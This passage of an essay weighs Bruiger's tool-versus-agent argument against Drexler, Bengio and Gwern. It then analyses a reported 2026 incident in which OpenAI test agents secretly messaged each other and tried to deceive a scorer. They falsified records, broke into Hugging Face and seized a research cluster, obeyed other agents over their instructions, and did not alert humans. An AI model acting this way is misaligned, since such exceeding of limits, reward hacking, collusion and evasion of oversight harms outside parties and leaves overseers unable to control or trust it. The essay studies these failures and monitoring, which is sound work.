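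Bruiger advises people to think through the foreseeable consequences of an intention before acting on it, not to avoid acting altogether. This is sensible, but it won't reveal the unforeseeable consequences. For those, it usually helps more to take a small step, see what happens and be ready to reverse it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in their model, where people can do better by revising the machine's measure as they go than by setting it once at the start.

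Suppose that each week the care home adds one more hour of cleaning and asks the residents how they are. Their well-being rises until there are 8 hours. In the fifth week, with 9 hours, it falls from 6 to 5.98, and the manager goes back to 8, so the mistake does almost no harm.

This works only if the effects show up quickly. If the residents' answers took four weeks to reach the manager, the bad news from the fifth week would arrive in the ninth. By then the staff would be cleaning for 13 hours and well-being would be down to 5.3. The manager could avoid this by waiting four weeks after every step, but a firm with impatient competitors might not wait that long. OpenAI was lucky that its users noticed the flattery within days. If the update had made people slightly more dependent on the model over several years, a weekend of monitoring would not have detected this.

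Some steps are also hard to reverse. OpenAI could restore the old model but not undo any decisions people made on the sycophantic one's advice. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. Withdrawing a model may also upset people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

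In other cases a small step is useless. Killing 99% of 100,000 rabbits would leave 1,000. If half of those were female and bred at the rate Dowding and colleagues cite, they would produce nearly 10,000 young in a season. Macquarie Island's managers had to remove every rabbit or the population would recover. But they could still learn from the failed attempt in 2010, and they changed their method before trying again.

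The case for small steps is fairly strong for retraining AI systems, because developers can keep the old version, release the new one to a few people and measure things that training didn't reward. It is much weaker for building the kind of autonomous agent Bruiger warns about, which might resist being switched off. Building such an agent may therefore be irreversible, unlike deciding not to build it.

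## What AI systems in use show about tools and agents

Bruiger thinks nobody should build agents, which he defines narrowly as self-producing systems that act on their own behalf. He sees many dangers in them and little advantage, and he suspects that people want them largely for psychological reasons, such as laziness and the habit of living among other agents. He would prefer that people build oracles, which only answer questions, and tools for particular tasks, with a deliberately limited capacity for self-improvement.

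Bruiger compares a voice-operated coffee maker with a general-purpose robot that works an ordinary coffee machine. The robot has no obvious advantage for making coffee. But the coffee maker could gain functions one at a time. It might order its own beans, then manage its water and electricity, and eventually control a robot body that brings the coffee to bed. Bruiger asks where people should draw the line but doesn't answer. His definition of an agent doesn't settle the question, because none of these additions would make the machine produce and maintain itself, yet the last version is much like Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

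Bruiger acknowledges that oracles pose their own problem, because someone who consults a superintelligent one has to rely on it as an elected official relies on experts. He thinks people can rationally trust advice only if they are roughly as intelligent as the adviser, and that any other trust is blind faith. A system that never acts could therefore still leave people with little real control.

### Drexler's AI services

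Bruiger takes much of his remedy from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler proposed that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some kind of task. One of these services would be developing new ones. If a hospital needed software to read a new type of scan, one system might collect examples, another train a model on them and a third test it. Together, the services could cover any task without any of them being a general agent.

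As Bruiger reports, Drexler contrasts this model with five common assumptions about advanced AI.

| Common assumption about an advanced AI | Drexler's services |
|---|---|
| It exists as an individual | Many components work together |
| It learns from its own experience | They learn from pooled training data |
| It develops by modifying itself | Developers construct and update them |
| It exists continuously | They start up on demand |
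| It pursues goals in the world | They perform specific tasks |

Bruiger asks how self-improvement differs from Drexler's "recursive technology improvement" in programming terms. The difference may be small, because if one service designs a better version of another, and that one designs a better version of the first, the collection improves itself even though no single system does. Bruiger also says that, according to Drexler, people should not automate the process of automation. That is hard to reconcile with a service for developing services. The most likely way to reconcile them is that people would keep making the decisions. Drexler argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options.

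The services model allows that someone may build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as taking for granted that concerns about agents are important. The post adds that anyone who built an aligned general AI, whether from tools or not, could probably build a misaligned agent by the same methods.

### A scientist that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more specific kind of adviser, called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Unlike Russell's machine, which has to decide how to act while uncertain about what people want, Scientist AI would be uncertain about how the world works and would not act at all.

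Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI for scientific research and, because they accept that people will build agents anyway, as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the probability was low enough.

### Why tools that act may win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that systems limited to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, who described a tool as a program that calculates the best action and displays it, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky wanted to show that programmers could easily leave out this last step, but his comparison also shows that they could easily add it to a tool.

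Gwern argues on economic grounds that a person who has to approve everything becomes the slowest part of the process, so the temptation to remove that person grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a reviewer takes another ten to check it. Removing the reviewer would double the rate. If a better AI takes only one minute, removing the reviewer would multiply the rate by eleven, because each decision would take one minute instead of eleven.

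The human reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study, run an experiment or look something up will learn faster than one that has to accept whatever data it gets. He adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act when acting wouldn't help.

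This second argument proves less than it seems to, because Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include deciding which part of a picture to examine closely, which endangers nobody. Intelligent systems may need to make many such choices without needing the freedom to send emails or spend money. He also acknowledges that an agent has to learn when not to act, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to teach.

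The economic argument is stronger, though it describes only a pressure to adopt agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop their adoption. Bruiger underestimates the pressure when he attributes the appeal of agents mostly to psychology, because a firm that lets its software act may be able to do more for less money.

### What developers built

Developers have built AI systems that act as well as advise. In a typical arrangement, software passes a task to a language model, the model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. A person specifies the task but not the steps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build such systems because users want them and they make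 business sense. It adds that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents in any case.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its longer technical report, confirms that the company trains and releases systems in which a model can delegate parts of a task to other models. OpenAI also uses coding agents internally. In tests in July 2026, it ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of them for several days.

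### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran those tests to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models.

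The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

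Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. By the time they stopped the tests, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because of a mistake. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR found that the attack grew out of this search, and that the agents seemed to want information about the scorer more than they wanted the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

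METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
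| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulative. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

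### How far to trust the accounts

Accounts of the motive changed as more evidence came out. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and might not have considered this cheating. A month later, after reading the agents' reasoning, METR found that the agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended and were mainly interested in the scorer.

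Most of what is known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed with METR on the questions to examine, supplied the records, and could remove confidential details. It allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI volunteered some embarrassing facts, which makes a whitewash less likely.

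The written reasoning is better evidence of motive than behaviour alone, but a model may write down reasons that did not cause its actions. The records are also incomplete, and agents falsified small parts of about 7% of them while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to take much of it on trust. This is the problem Bruiger describes with oracles, though here the adviser was less reliable than a human researcher, not more intelligent.

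The records also don't show how often agents misbehave. The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, but nobody knows how many of the other agents would have joined in if they had found the board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents show that such behaviour recurs, but we would also need the number of times agents behaved properly to know how common it is.

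### Three explanations

The agents may have been pursuing their assigned goal by means that nobody intended. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, describing much of the behaviour as reward hacking made worse by the agents' reluctance to give up on impossible tasks. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, so most of the agents that looked for another way to complete their task had no legitimate one.

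But the assigned goal was to get the flag using only the specified flaw, and the instructions warned the agents that any other approach would fail. An agent that had this goal would have reported that the task was impossible, but these agents aimed for a pass. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and scoring code became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them. The model seems to have learned to get its work marked as correct, much as the system described earlier learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

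This explanation does not easily account for the agents that gave up their own chance of passing. Some deliberately broke the program they were supposed to attack, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the others this way. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which copies of a model work together on one task. A habit of cooperating learned in that training could also explain the sacrifices.

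A second possibility is that the agents had a goal of their own. The sacrifices are evidence against one such goal, Bruiger's final goal of existing. One agent volunteered for an experiment after another asked it to accept "permadeath". The agents took more care to preserve their work than themselves. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left. Bostrom expects roughly this behavior from software that can be copied.

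If any goal that nobody assigned counts as an agent's own, then getting a pass by any available means might qualify. It meets Armstrong's rough test, since agents with different tasks kept working towards the same outcome after repeated setbacks. But the model doesn't seem to pursue it everywhere. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that it has in ChatGPT. A final goal should not disappear so easily when the setting changes, though the software may have made the behaviour harder without affecting the goal.

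The third explanation is imitation. Human writing is full of hackers, conspiracies and comrades who sacrifice themselves for the group, and the agents often wrote in that style. They called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and one greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" Imitation would also explain why the setting made so much difference. It doesn't easily explain why the probing increased during training by reward, or how the agents kept up days of technical work towards one goal. The agents may have picked up their tone and team spirit from human text and their aim from training by reward.

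On present evidence, a learned aim of passing the test explains more of the agents' behavior than the alternatives do. The evidence also somewhat supports Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, since 66 of the 100 agents showed an interest in credentials or infrastructure of general use. This support is limited because all the agents were taking the same test, while the thesis is about agents with very different final goals.

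### Tools, agents and meta-tools

None of these systems produced or maintained itself, so by Bruiger's definition they were tools. But they behaved as he says agents do, and did not simply obey commands as he says tools do. They considered whether the attack was within their instructions, disagreed about it, and mostly went ahead anyway.

Bruiger does allow for something between a conventional tool and a true agent, which he calls a "meta-tool". A conventional tool follows a method that a programmer wrote, whereas people give a meta-tool a command and leave it to create the method. He says the whole problem of control comes from wanting meta-tools. He also associates them with systems that satisfy the measure of success instead of the real goal, which describes the incident well, although he was writing five years before it happened.

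However, the category covers both a chatbot that writes a spreadsheet formula and 700 agents breaking into a company, so it doesn't separate safe systems from dangerous ones. It also undermines his claim that a system which is not autopoietic can have only its programmers' goals, because no programmer at OpenAI wanted to deceive the scorer or attack Hugging Face.

Heylighen's version of the claim, that language models take their goals from users' prompts, has a similar difficulty, because many of the prompts in this case came from other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped on the grounds that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Its goal came from outside, as Heylighen would expect, but no human had supplied it.

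The incident also raises a difficulty for the services model. Each agent started on demand, had a specific task and a limited budget, and came from a model that developers had trained on pooled data. In these respects the agents resembled Drexler's services more than the single, continuous, self-modifying AI that he argued against. But the message board gave them a shared memory that outlasted any one of them and a way to assign each other work. Drexler could answer that his services would not have had as much freedom to choose their own steps. If so, the safety of the services model depends mainly on that restriction, and much less on dividing the work among many short-lived systems.

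### Whether the danger came from human decisions

In Bruiger's Deep Blue example, the people who gave the order were to blame for the catastrophe. Human decisions also contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and turned off the filters that normally block such activity to measure what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity disabled a shared service, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests without recognising what the agents had been doing.

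These decisions were ordinary ones that turned out badly, such as restarting work after a repair, and none resembles the order to Deep Blue. Nobody told the agents to attack anyone outside the test, and their instructions prohibited it. If Bruiger means that a tool does great harm only when someone tells it to do something plainly reckless, the incident is a counterexample, although the harm was modest compared with the catastrophe he describes. If he means only that human decisions are among the causes, he is right, but the same would be true of harm done by an autopoietic AI, because somebody would have decided to build it.

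People can also hold a system back. OpenAI reports that after the incident it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The incident supports Bruiger's practical advice more than his reason for it. A system that could only suggest an attack would not have carried one out, and tighter limits on what the agents could reach would have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. But a developer would need such limits and monitoring whether or not the system had any stake in its own existence.
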